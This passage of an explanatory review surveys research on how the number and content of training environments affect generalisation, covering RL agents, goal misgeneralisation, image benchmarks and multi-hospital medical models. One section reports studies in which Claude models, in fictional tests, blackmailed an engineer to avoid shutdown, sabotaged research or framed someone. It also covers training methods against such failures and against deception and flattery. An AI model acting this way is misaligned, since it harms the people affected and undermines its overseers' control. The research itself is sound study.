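Every score outside the training environment fell. With the other starting model, four out of six fell, for a total of 16 out of 18.

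Many of these losses, however, reflect forgetting. The models needed some basic competence before the experiment, so Liu and colleagues trained one briefly in WebShop and the other on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. In 11 of the 18 cases, the supposedly new environment was therefore one the model had already practised in, and all 11 scores fell. In the seven genuinely new cases, five scores fell and two rose slightly. Those seven are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to know how an agent will cope with an environment it has never seen.

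Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, obtained more favourable results with a similar design. They trained two sizes of model in each of five environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game and the grid world BabyAI) and tested them in the other four. The average score in the other environments rose in eight of the ten cases, with changes ranging from −3.2 to +6.7 points. Gains in the training environment were much larger, at 15 to 79 points.

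The two studies disagree even where they use the same pair of environments. In Liu's experiments, training in ALFWorld cut the WebShop score of the model that had practised in WebShop from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent. In Xi's experiments, it raised the WebShop score from 15.3 to 21.9 per cent for the smaller model and from 28.6 to 34.3 per cent for the larger. Earlier practice probably explains part of the difference, since a model's score can fall further in an environment it has just learned. The studies also used different families of language model.

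Some of the individual changes behind Xi's averages are large. The larger model scored 28.6 per cent on WebShop before training, 10.3 per cent after training in BabyAI, and 47.1 per cent after training on search questions instead. Xi and colleagues link such differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and to what the agent sees and can do there. BabyAI, for instance, is the only one of the five that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. An agent that has learned to pick from the list may struggle in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. If so, the list plays the same role as the mark on the X-rays, and training in BabyAI alone could never reveal that the agent relies on it.

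### Which environments to add

If one environment can help and another can harm, developers need a way to choose between them. Song and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose environments that resemble the ones where the agent will work. They ranked their environments by how closely the descriptions of their topics and tools matched those in a benchmark. Training on the most similar half and training on the least similar half gave nearly the same score, and both were much better than no training. They conclude that the model was learning general skills in using tools rather than facts about particular software. Similar descriptions may also be a poor guide to whether two environments require the same skills.

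Liu and colleagues also found that similarity of topic was a poor predictor of how well training in one environment transferred to another. SciWorld resembles a harder version of ALFWorld, with laboratory equipment in place of household objects. Yet agents trained in ALFWorld succeeded in SciWorld 10 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for agents trained on the box puzzle and 13.8 per cent for those trained in the shop.

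They propose that two other properties matter more: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how long a plan it needs. They measured the first by the average number of characters in each observation and the second by the average number of steps an agent took, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did the least damage to other skills, scored high or fairly high on both measures. WebShop has long observations but needs shorter plans, while ALFWorld's observations are about half as long as those in the other environments.

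This evidence is weak because four environments could fall in the same order on many other properties. The difference in planning is also small, at 42 steps for ALFWorld and 43.5 for SciWorld. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

Another approach is to choose training environments based on where the agent fails. After a round of training, Dong and colleagues tested their agent on new tasks, had a language model identify the environments where the agent was weak, and generated more training tasks for those. Two such rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on database work from 29.5 to 38.1 per cent and on a function-calling benchmark from 52.4 to 55.8 per cent. But these gains are relative to the same model before the extra training. Showing that the targeting helped would require a comparison with a model trained on the same number of new tasks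 chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues tested one of their proposed properties more directly by changing their existing environments. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read. For example, an agent doing household chores might read that a monitor in the room was showing a shopping page. The goals, available actions and rewards stayed the same.

After training in WebShop with the added text, the starting model in the table had an average success rate of 17.7 per cent in the other three environments, compared with 13.3 per cent after training without the text and 18 per cent before training. Across three training environments and two starting models, the combined score in the other environments rose with the added text in all six comparisons, while performance in the training environment changed by no more than about four points.

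The number of environments was the same with and without the extra text, so this improvement came from a change in their content. Liu and colleagues take it as proof that richer observations help agents generalise. But the added text also varied, which may have taught the agents to ignore irrelevant details. Adding the same irrelevant passage every time would make the observations longer without making them more varied, which would help show whether length or variety matters.

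## Experiments that vary what the environments reveal

Liu and colleagues kept the number of environments fixed and changed what the agent read in them. Other researchers have changed whether an agent can earn the same reward in training by pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend. In the standard version of CoinRun it can, because the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has only learned to go right still reaches it.

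### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. This goal is a proxy that required much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They contrast goal misgeneralisation with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into an obstacle.

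A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. Acting at random would usually have earned a reward of about zero. They define a goal only by behaviour, so an agent can have a "goal" in this sense without representing it internally.

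Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When the team trained other agents with the coin randomly placed in just 2 per cent of levels, those agents missed it far less often in the test. Larger shares reduced the failures further.

The number of levels can therefore matter less than what they contain. In a training set of 16,000 levels, 2 per cent would be only 320. Goal misgeneralisation may even require ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trained on too little variety tends to memorise sequences of moves, so in a new level it fails through incompetence before its goal makes any difference.

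Shah and colleagues instead varied the length of training episodes. Their agents earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents that trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced monster-free periods and behaved almost exactly like agents that had trained on the full 200.

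The reward was correct throughout the short episodes. The agents earned points for apples and never for shields, so they had the information to tell the two apart. But preferring shields almost never lost them many points.

The same thing can happen with examples in a prompt. Shah's team showed a language model ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. All ten examples were consistent with the rule that the model should ask at least one question before answering.

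### When an agent with the wrong goal passes training

A 2 per cent share worked well in CoinRun, but a smaller share might not, because an agent can ignore very rare levels and still have a high average score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner.

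They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

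Training rarely finds the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume only that it finds some policy whose average score is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. This ε is the optimisation slack. They prove that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one policy meets that standard in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where its average score on the true goal falls short of the best by more than βC.

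A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose α is 1 in 1,000 and the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of deployment levels. An agent scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it does not. Three agents would then have these results:

| Agent | Average score in training | Average score in deployment | Average loss on its worst kind of level |
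|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seeks the cheese but gets lost in 1 level in 500 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.999 | 0.10 | 1 |

If the slack is 0.001, the agent that goes to the corner passes training. It even scores higher in training than the agent that seeks the cheese but sometimes gets lost, much as the mark on the X-rays at hospitals A and B predicts more accurately than the lungs do.

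Adding more levels in the same proportions would not change this. Ten thousand levels would include about ten with the cheese elsewhere, and a million would include about a thousand, but going to the corner would still average about 0.999. If a developer drew only 100 levels at random, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none had the cheese elsewhere.

The average loss depends on how much the proxy loses on each distinguishing level, as well as on the share of levels that are distinguishing. If going to the corner lost only 0.01 on each such level, for instance because the cheese was a short detour away, 10 per cent of levels would have to be distinguishing to produce the same average loss of 0.001. This may explain a result that surprised Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around one corner of the maze, and the agents kept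 using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Many of the training levels separated the cheese from the exact corner, but heading for the corner still brought an agent close to the cheese.

The theorem proves that a bad policy can pass, not that training will produce it. Whether training does so depends partly on which goal the network learns more easily. An α above ε does not rule out every bad policy either. If α is 2 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, an agent could go to the corner in half of the levels where the cheese is elsewhere and still pass.

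Whether a level counts as distinguishing also depends on the proxy. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to find a yellow line placed at random in a maze. The random placement ruled out position as a proxy, but the target in every training level was both yellow and a line. When the team then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Adding more levels that varied only the position would not have separated colour from shape, just as the rank condition of Zhou and colleagues fails if the environments do not vary in some direction.

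### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

A developer who knew the proxy could add levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for a method that works without this knowledge. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Their alternative, minimax expected regret, uses the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own score. It aims for the policy with the lowest average regret on whichever mixture of levels makes that policy's regret highest.

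The last column of the table gives each agent's worst-case regret. The agent that goes to the corner has by far the highest of the three, because an adversary could choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere. The value of α doesn't affect worst-case regret, since the adversary can ignore the original proportions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best score in deployment. In their basic setting, the agent can see the whole level, so a perfect policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an expected regret of at most ε on each level, and so at most ε on average, however often each level occurs in deployment. They also prove a weaker version for agents that see only part of a level.

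An adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret could waste training on impossible levels. If walls surround the cheese, every agent scores zero and learns nothing from practice. The regret on such a level is also zero, because no agent could have done better.

Training can only approximate this adversary. One method, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between examining new levels drawn from the usual distribution and training the agent on levels from the store. Suppose α is 1 in 1,000, the store holds 1,000 levels, and the agent always goes to the corner. If the method kept every high-regret level it found, it would have about 100 levels with the cheese elsewhere after examining 100,000. These would make up 10 per cent of the store, compared with 0.1 per cent of the original distribution.

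A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. It can therefore produce a set of similar levels from one rare level.

### The share of informative levels that was enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary random sampling in three simple games. The first was the corner maze. In the second, also a maze, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that still collected every key wasted time.

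They trained agents with α between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and judged whether each agent had learned the intended goal by its score on distinguishing levels. Training length in each game did not depend on α, so the comparison isolates the effect of the mix of levels.

With random sampling, agents misgeneralised in the corner maze and the key game until α reached about 10 per cent. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Agents trained with a lower α still scored well on ordinary levels and were good at achieving the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so they had learned the skills but not the intended goal. Training for much longer made agents only slightly more robust in the dish maze.

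Together with the 2 per cent in CoinRun, these results suggest that a small share can suffice, but they do not give developers a figure to use elsewhere. The required share differed about tenfold even between two mazes with the same mouse and cheese. The theorem does not predict this difference because it leaves out how easily an agent learns each goal.

Choosing levels by regret usually reduced the share needed. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at an α of 1 per cent, and some worked at lower values. The most successful method combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score on each level. It worked in all three games at every non-zero α the team tried, including 1 in 100,000.

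That exact calculation is possible in a small maze, where a program can solve the level, but rarely in a realistic task. The practical alternative is to treat the agent's highest score so far on a level as the best possible score. If the agent always goes to the corner and has never reached cheese placed elsewhere, its highest score on that level is zero and so is its estimated regret, just as if the cheese were walled in.

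This problem was serious in the key game, where chests were so scarce on distinguishing levels that agents seldom scored highly by chance, and the estimates of regret were too low. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than random sampling. A developer who uses regret to find informative environments therefore needs a good estimate of the score a successful agent would get in them, and the agent's own past scores are the least reliable guide where it has learned the wrong goal.

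### Informative levels must exist and have the right reward

The theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels once they find them. A level generator must therefore be able to produce such levels, even if it seldom does. Replay alone cannot help when α is zero, because it can only repeat levels the generator has already drawn. ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even then, but only when the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, such as moving the cheese out of the corner.

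The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can choose from. In the X-ray example, a developer could edit images to add or remove the corner mark without changing the diagnosis, producing cases in which the mark no longer matches the disease. But these edits would not expose a model's reliance on some property of a scanner that hasn't been built yet.

The other main assumption is that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the reward can be computed from the cheese's location, but harder for an agent that writes software. Suppose the true goal is a correct program and the proxy is a program that passes the tests. The distinguishing tasks are those where a wrong program passes, but if the tests also determine the reward, training on those tasks rewards the proxy. The developer would need a more accurate check for those tasks.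 Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work.

### Safety training with tools that the model does not need

Experiments on the safety training of language models raise a similar question, although the distinguishing situations are harder to list than in a maze. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models, made by the AI company Anthropic, sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents. In fictional scenarios, for example, a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

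Nearly all of the safety training for these models had consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training taught the models how to respond to harmful requests in a chat, but that in unfamiliar settings they fell back on patterns from their pretraining text, which includes stories about dangerous AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

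To test whether more varied environments would help, the researchers trained an early version of the same model by reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. In the basic environments, a user made a harmful request or tried to talk the model out of its rules, usually with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The augmented environments kept the same user messages but added tool descriptions and more varied and complex system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a user was always present. The tests were quite different, because the model acted on its own and faced temptations to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

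Mixing in the augmented environments improved performance on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" alongside the results, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, also calls it small. The more modest description fits the results better, because the researchers report only that test scores improved faster during training, which need not mean that the models' final scores differed much.

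The result is still notable because the user requests did not change. The absence of tools in the basic environments may have played the same role as the position of the coin in CoinRun. If every safety example is a plain chat, a model that behaves well only in plain chats earns full reward. Adding tool descriptions breaks the link between safety examples and plain chat, even when the tools have no use. But some of the new system prompts were also written to make the harmful request look acceptable, so the model may have benefited from harder examples as well as more varied ones.

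### Training on close copies of the test

A more obvious remedy is to train on the situations where the model fails. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios closely resembling their tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which it did not misbehave. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

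| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Close copies of the tests, temptation resisted | about 30 million | 15% |
| Close copies, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice dataset achieved the same result as training on the largest set of copies, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also generalised better, with the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of copies. Training on copies of a test can thus remove the failure that the test measures but leave related failures in place, which also makes the test less useful for detecting them.

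The datasets differed in their responses as well as their situations. In a final step, a model had rewritten the advice responses to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Unfamiliar situations alone therefore did little, and the model also needed responses that showed how to reason about them.

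Training on documents can also generalise. In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. The researchers do not know which qualities of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

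Other evidence suggests that targeted training can sometimes generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in simulated conversations of several turns, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each failure, such as three for privacy violations (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). This may have helped the methods generalise, because a shortcut that improves the score on one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them.

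A model can do well on a new deception benchmark and still behave dishonestly in other settings, so these results are compatible with a less favourable assessment from inside Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of models, partly to predict how training will affect their alignment.

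## Studies of existing datasets with several environments

With hospital scans or wildlife photographs, researchers have to use the environments that exist, whereas in a maze they can decide how often the cheese is in the corner. Adding an existing environment also changes several things at once. Such datasets can still show how many environments developers usually have and what happened when researchers added more.

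### Photographs, paintings and sketches

The DomainBed benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz combines seven image datasets. In one of them, PACS, the environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the model must recognise the same seven kinds of object in all four. Because the benchmark holds out one environment for testing, a model trains on three environments in PACS and at most five in the other datasets.

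Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and CORAL, which pushes the average and spread of a network's internal features to match across environments. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same number of tuning trials. ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy in the test environments, compared with 66.0 for IRM and 67.2 for CORAL, the best method. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7 per cent, against 84.5. They suspect that a larger network, random edits to the training images and careful tuning explain this, and acknowledge that rival methods might gain from the same changes.

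Researchers have since reported higher scores, but better tuning has raised ERM's score too. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) adjusted ERM's training length, starting weights and regularisation, and it then outperformed every leading specialised method on DomainBed's datasets. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists newer methods that score between 85 and 87 per cent on PACS, compared with 83.8 for ERM, but that ERM score is about two points below the one from 2020. The two highest scores come from mixture-of-experts networks, which divide the work among subnetworks, so the architecture may account for some of the gain.

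In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat ERM by about two to four points when the researchers trained only the last part of the network. When they trained the whole network, the new method scored 95.0 per cent, ERM 95.1 and IRM 95.2. They ran this second test only on the photographs in PACS, where there was little room for improvement.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, on data that combine signals such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and gave ERM and eight specialised methods the same tuning. They call the gains over ERM marginal, which is true for judging sentiment (66.6 per cent for the best method, 65.6 for ERM) but not for diagnosing motor faults (78.2 per cent for the best method, 69.9 for ERM). It is hard to know which method to choose, because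 the one that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last on motor faults, below ERM. A model trained on data from the target environment diagnosed 99.9 per cent of the motor faults correctly, so ERM was also far from the limit of that task.

### Why pooling is hard to beat

Weak tuning explains why some published gains over ERM disappeared in fairer comparisons, but not why methods that use each image's environment label fail to beat ERM, which ignores the labels, even when all are tuned equally.

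One possible reason is that there are too few environments, as Wang, Wu and Zhang argue. Another is that the environments do not differ enough, which would fit Zheng and Teng's emphasis on larger shifts. They may also differ in the wrong way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes how images look but probably not how an image relates to its correct label. For example, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog".

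Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*. If one classifier is the best possible in every environment, knowing the environment brings no benefit. They prove that pooling is worse than a method that receives information about the environment if the right answer depends on the environment, as when different readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. The improvement is at most the share of inputs on which the best classifier with that information and the best one without it disagree. These results concern the best possible classifiers, and a network trained on three styles of image may still rely on backgrounds or textures that fail in the fourth.

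The coloured digits are an exception because comparing environments should help there. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5. All nine methods scored about 52 when they used held-back data from the training environments instead. The training environments contained enough information to improve on ERM, but accuracy on those environments did not identify the settings that would achieve this.

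### From five hospitals to 120,000 molecular scaffolds

If a shortage of environments were the whole explanation, specialised methods should do well on datasets with hundreds or thousands of them. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets from real applications, including these six:

| Task | Environment | Number of environments | Score in familiar environments | Score in new environments |
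|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 5 | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Locating heads of wheat in field images | Imaging session | 47 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying genetic treatments from cell images | Laboratory batch | 51 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Naming animals in photographs | Camera | 323 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Completing computer code | Code repository | 8,421 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Predicting the results of laboratory tests on molecules | Molecular scaffold | 120,084 | 34.4 | 27.2 |

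The counts include the environments used for testing. All the scores are for ERM and run from 0 to 100, but the measure differs between tasks. The table therefore cannot show whether the gap shrinks as environments are added. It also cannot show how common such gaps are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which ERM did much worse in new environments. They left out datasets without a large drop, such as those for object recognition by self-driving cars in different places.

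Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, IRM and a method that focuses on the training environment with the highest error. On the animal photographs, with more than 200 training cameras, CORAL scored 32.8, slightly above ERM's 31.0, but IRM scored only 15.1. On the molecules, with more than 40,000 training scaffolds, CORAL scored 17.9 and IRM 15.6, compared with 27.2 for ERM. Having many environments was therefore not enough to make these methods work.

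The molecules are a poor test of methods that compare environments, however, because each scaffold has fewer than four molecules on average. A method can hardly measure how a feature relates to the answer within one environment from so few examples.

On the tumour slides, ERM's score in the new hospital also varied between runs that used the same training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A study that compared two sets of hospitals with one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the hospitals.

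### Training on more hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 311,400 intensive-care stays from four data sources in the United States and Europe to train and test models that predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When they trained on one source and tested on another, the AUC fell by as much as 0.21. A model trained on three sources usually did about as well on the fourth as the best of the three single-source models. Pooling is still valuable because a developer does not know in advance which single source would be best.

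Five specialised methods brought no consistent improvement. One of them, which penalises differences in error between environments, raised the AUC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 at the Swiss source but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 at one of the American sources.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that four sources may be too few for specialised methods to find invariant relations, but they also suspect that ERM improves as hospitals are added. One of their sources, the eICU database, covers 208 American hospitals. When earlier researchers split it by region, they found that ordinary models already worked well across regions. With so many hospitals, almost any new one may resemble one in the training data. Specialised methods might then help only when there are enough hospitals to reveal the invariant features but too few for ERM to work well.

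A model's average performance at new hospitals can hide large differences between them. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, took 46 of the eICU hospitals, trained a model on half of them to predict death, and tested it on each of the others. The AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. A low AUC doesn't prove the model transferred badly, because deaths may be harder to predict at some hospitals. At the largest test hospital, the model reached 0.849 without training on any local patients, while a model trained on 2,400 local patients reached 0.796.

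The advantage of outside data shrinks as local data accumulate. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports this pattern at three institutions but finds no single number of patients at which local training caught up.

None of these studies measures how performance at new hospitals changes as the number of training hospitals rises, as the robotics researchers did with rooms, so the central question remains open. Reviews don't settle it either. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* calls diverse training data crucial, but bases this on individual reports, such as one of a model trained on five hospital datasets that lost only about 1.2 per cent of its accuracy elsewhere. Because there was no version trained on fewer hospitals for comparison, it is unclear whether the number of hospitals contributed to that result.

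### When an added hospital does harm

Adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases. Compton and colleagues checked whether the models in those 47 cases were using the hospital as a shortcut. If a model does this, its accuracy should rise for sick patients from the hospital where disease is more common and for healthy patients from the other hospital, and fall for everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases.

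A network can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A network could tell with 99.6 per cent accuracy which of two pairs of collections an X-ray came from, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre. Cropping out the corner marks would therefore not remove the shortcut.

The harm tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. The balanced data from both hospitals gave better results than the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 cases, but better results than the original hospital's data alone in only 33.

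A simpler mechanism could explain part of the harm. Adding a hospital with little disease makes a model less likely to classify any patient as sick, whether or not it recognises the hospital, and balancing the disease rates would reverse that too. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16 per cent, presumably because the models missed most of the sick patients. Comparing AUCs within each hospital would help to separate the explanations, because AUC does not depend on the threshold for classifying a patient as sick.

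*Predicting alcohol dependence from multi‐site brain structural measures* reports a similar problem at sites left out of training, which Compton's team did not test. Classifiers trained on brain scans from sites with both dependent and healthy participants had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.66 at left-out sites. The researchers then added scans from sites that had only dependent participants. This raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.91 when the data were split randomly, so that the same sites appeared in training and testing, but at left-out sites the AUC was only 0.56. Results varied so much between sites that the drop at left-out sites is uncertain, but the apparent gain clearly did not transfer to them. After the researchers also added sites with only healthy participants, the AUC at left-out sites was 0.64.

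The effect of adding a hospital also depends on where the model will be used. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict death in intensive care at 12 of the eICU hospitals, with 1,500 stays from each. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01.

### More data from the same two environments

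In *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) kept two training environments and varied only the amount of data. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. As they added training images, the network's error fell steadily on images rotated by small angles, but stayed high and sometimes rose at large angles. In PACS, extra paintings and sketches steadily reduced the error on photographs, but the error on some other styles barely fell.

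They also analyse a simple case that shows why extra data can stop helping. In hospital terms, suppose each patient has a single score with random noise of standard deviation 1. Sick patients average μ above their hospital's midpoint and healthy ones μ below it, and hospitals differ only in their midpoints. Training on equal amounts of data from two hospitals sets the cut-off halfway between their midpoints. With unlimited data, the error at a new hospital is

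½[Φ(−μ − D) + Φ(−μ + D)],

where D is the distance from the new hospital's midpoint to the cut-off, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 1 and the training midpoints are 1.2 apart, the error is 20 per cent at each training hospital, 16 per cent at a new hospital halfway between them, and 42 per cent at one whose midpoint is 2 units from the cut-off. More patients from the same two hospitals cannot lower any of these figures.

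Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance can be guaranteed for targets inside the convex hull of the training environments, meaning mixtures of them, but not for targets outside it. For example, the mark rule has 10 per cent error at hospital A and 20 per cent at hospital B, so if a new hospital drew 30 per cent of its patients from A's population and 70 per cent from B's, the rule would have 17 per cent error there. Any mixture of A and B would give an error between 10 and 20 per cent, so hospital C, where the error is 90 per cent, cannot be one.

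Their experiments do not test this boundary, however, because the targets were outside the hull. A mixture of upright images and images turned by 60 degrees contains none turned by 30, and a mixture of paintings and sketches contains no photographs. Error still fell on these targets, which supports the looser conclusion that more data from the same environments helps with targets that resemble them.

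### Separating the number of hospitals from the amount of data

A developer who adds a hospital changes the number of environments, the total amount of data, the mix of patients and scanners, and often the standard of labelling. A matched-size design separates the number of hospitals from the total amount of data. For example, a researcher could train models on four sets of X-rays and test them all at the same new hospitals:

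| Training set | Hospitals | X-rays from each | Total X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few hospitals, less data | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Many hospitals, less data | 12 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Few hospitals, more data | 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Many hospitals, more data | 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

A developer who has 1,000 X-rays from each of three hospitals and adds nine similar hospitals quadruples both the number of hospitals and the total number of X-rays, moving from the top row to the bottom row. Comparing the two sets of 3,000 X-rays shows the effect of adding hospitals while the total stays fixed. Comparing the two sets from three hospitals shows the effect of adding X-rays while the hospitals stay fixed. Neither comparison can hold the number of X-rays per hospital constant, which matters for methods that measure relations within each hospital.

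*A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis* compares a model trained on 3,167 liver cases from a single hospital with one trained on the same number of cases from 15 hospitals. At three outside hospitals, the 15-hospital model classified 89.1, 82.6 and 81.3 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 84.6, 81.0 and 80.1 per cent for the single-hospital model. Training on more hospitals therefore improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points at one outside hospital and by less than two points at the other two.

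*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) also found a small difference between training on one site and training on six. The researchers trained models to trace nerve-fibre bundles in brain scans, using 20 people from either one site or six. On a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the correct answer, the six-site model scored 64.9 and the single-site model 63.1 at the five sites that only the six-site model had trained on. But the six-site model was ahead by almost as much at the site both had trained on, so the gain probably did not come from familiarity with the other five.

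Both studies tested only one hospital as the single training source, and another might have given a different result. Shen and colleagues showed how much the choice of hospitals can matter by starting with one hospital's data and adding the same amount of data in three ways. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised a simple model's AUC at the original hospital from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of all the available hospitals left it at 0.842, so including more hospitals was no better than choosing three similar ones. Measuring similarity requires data from the target hospital, so this approach suits a developer who knows the target. For unseen hospitals, a researcher would need to repeat the matched comparison with many random sets of training hospitals and report the spread of results.

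The content of added images can matter more than their appearance. *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* found that replacing some of one centre's X-rays with another's improved performance. Whether the training images showed dental work made a significant difference, while brightness and contrast mattered less.

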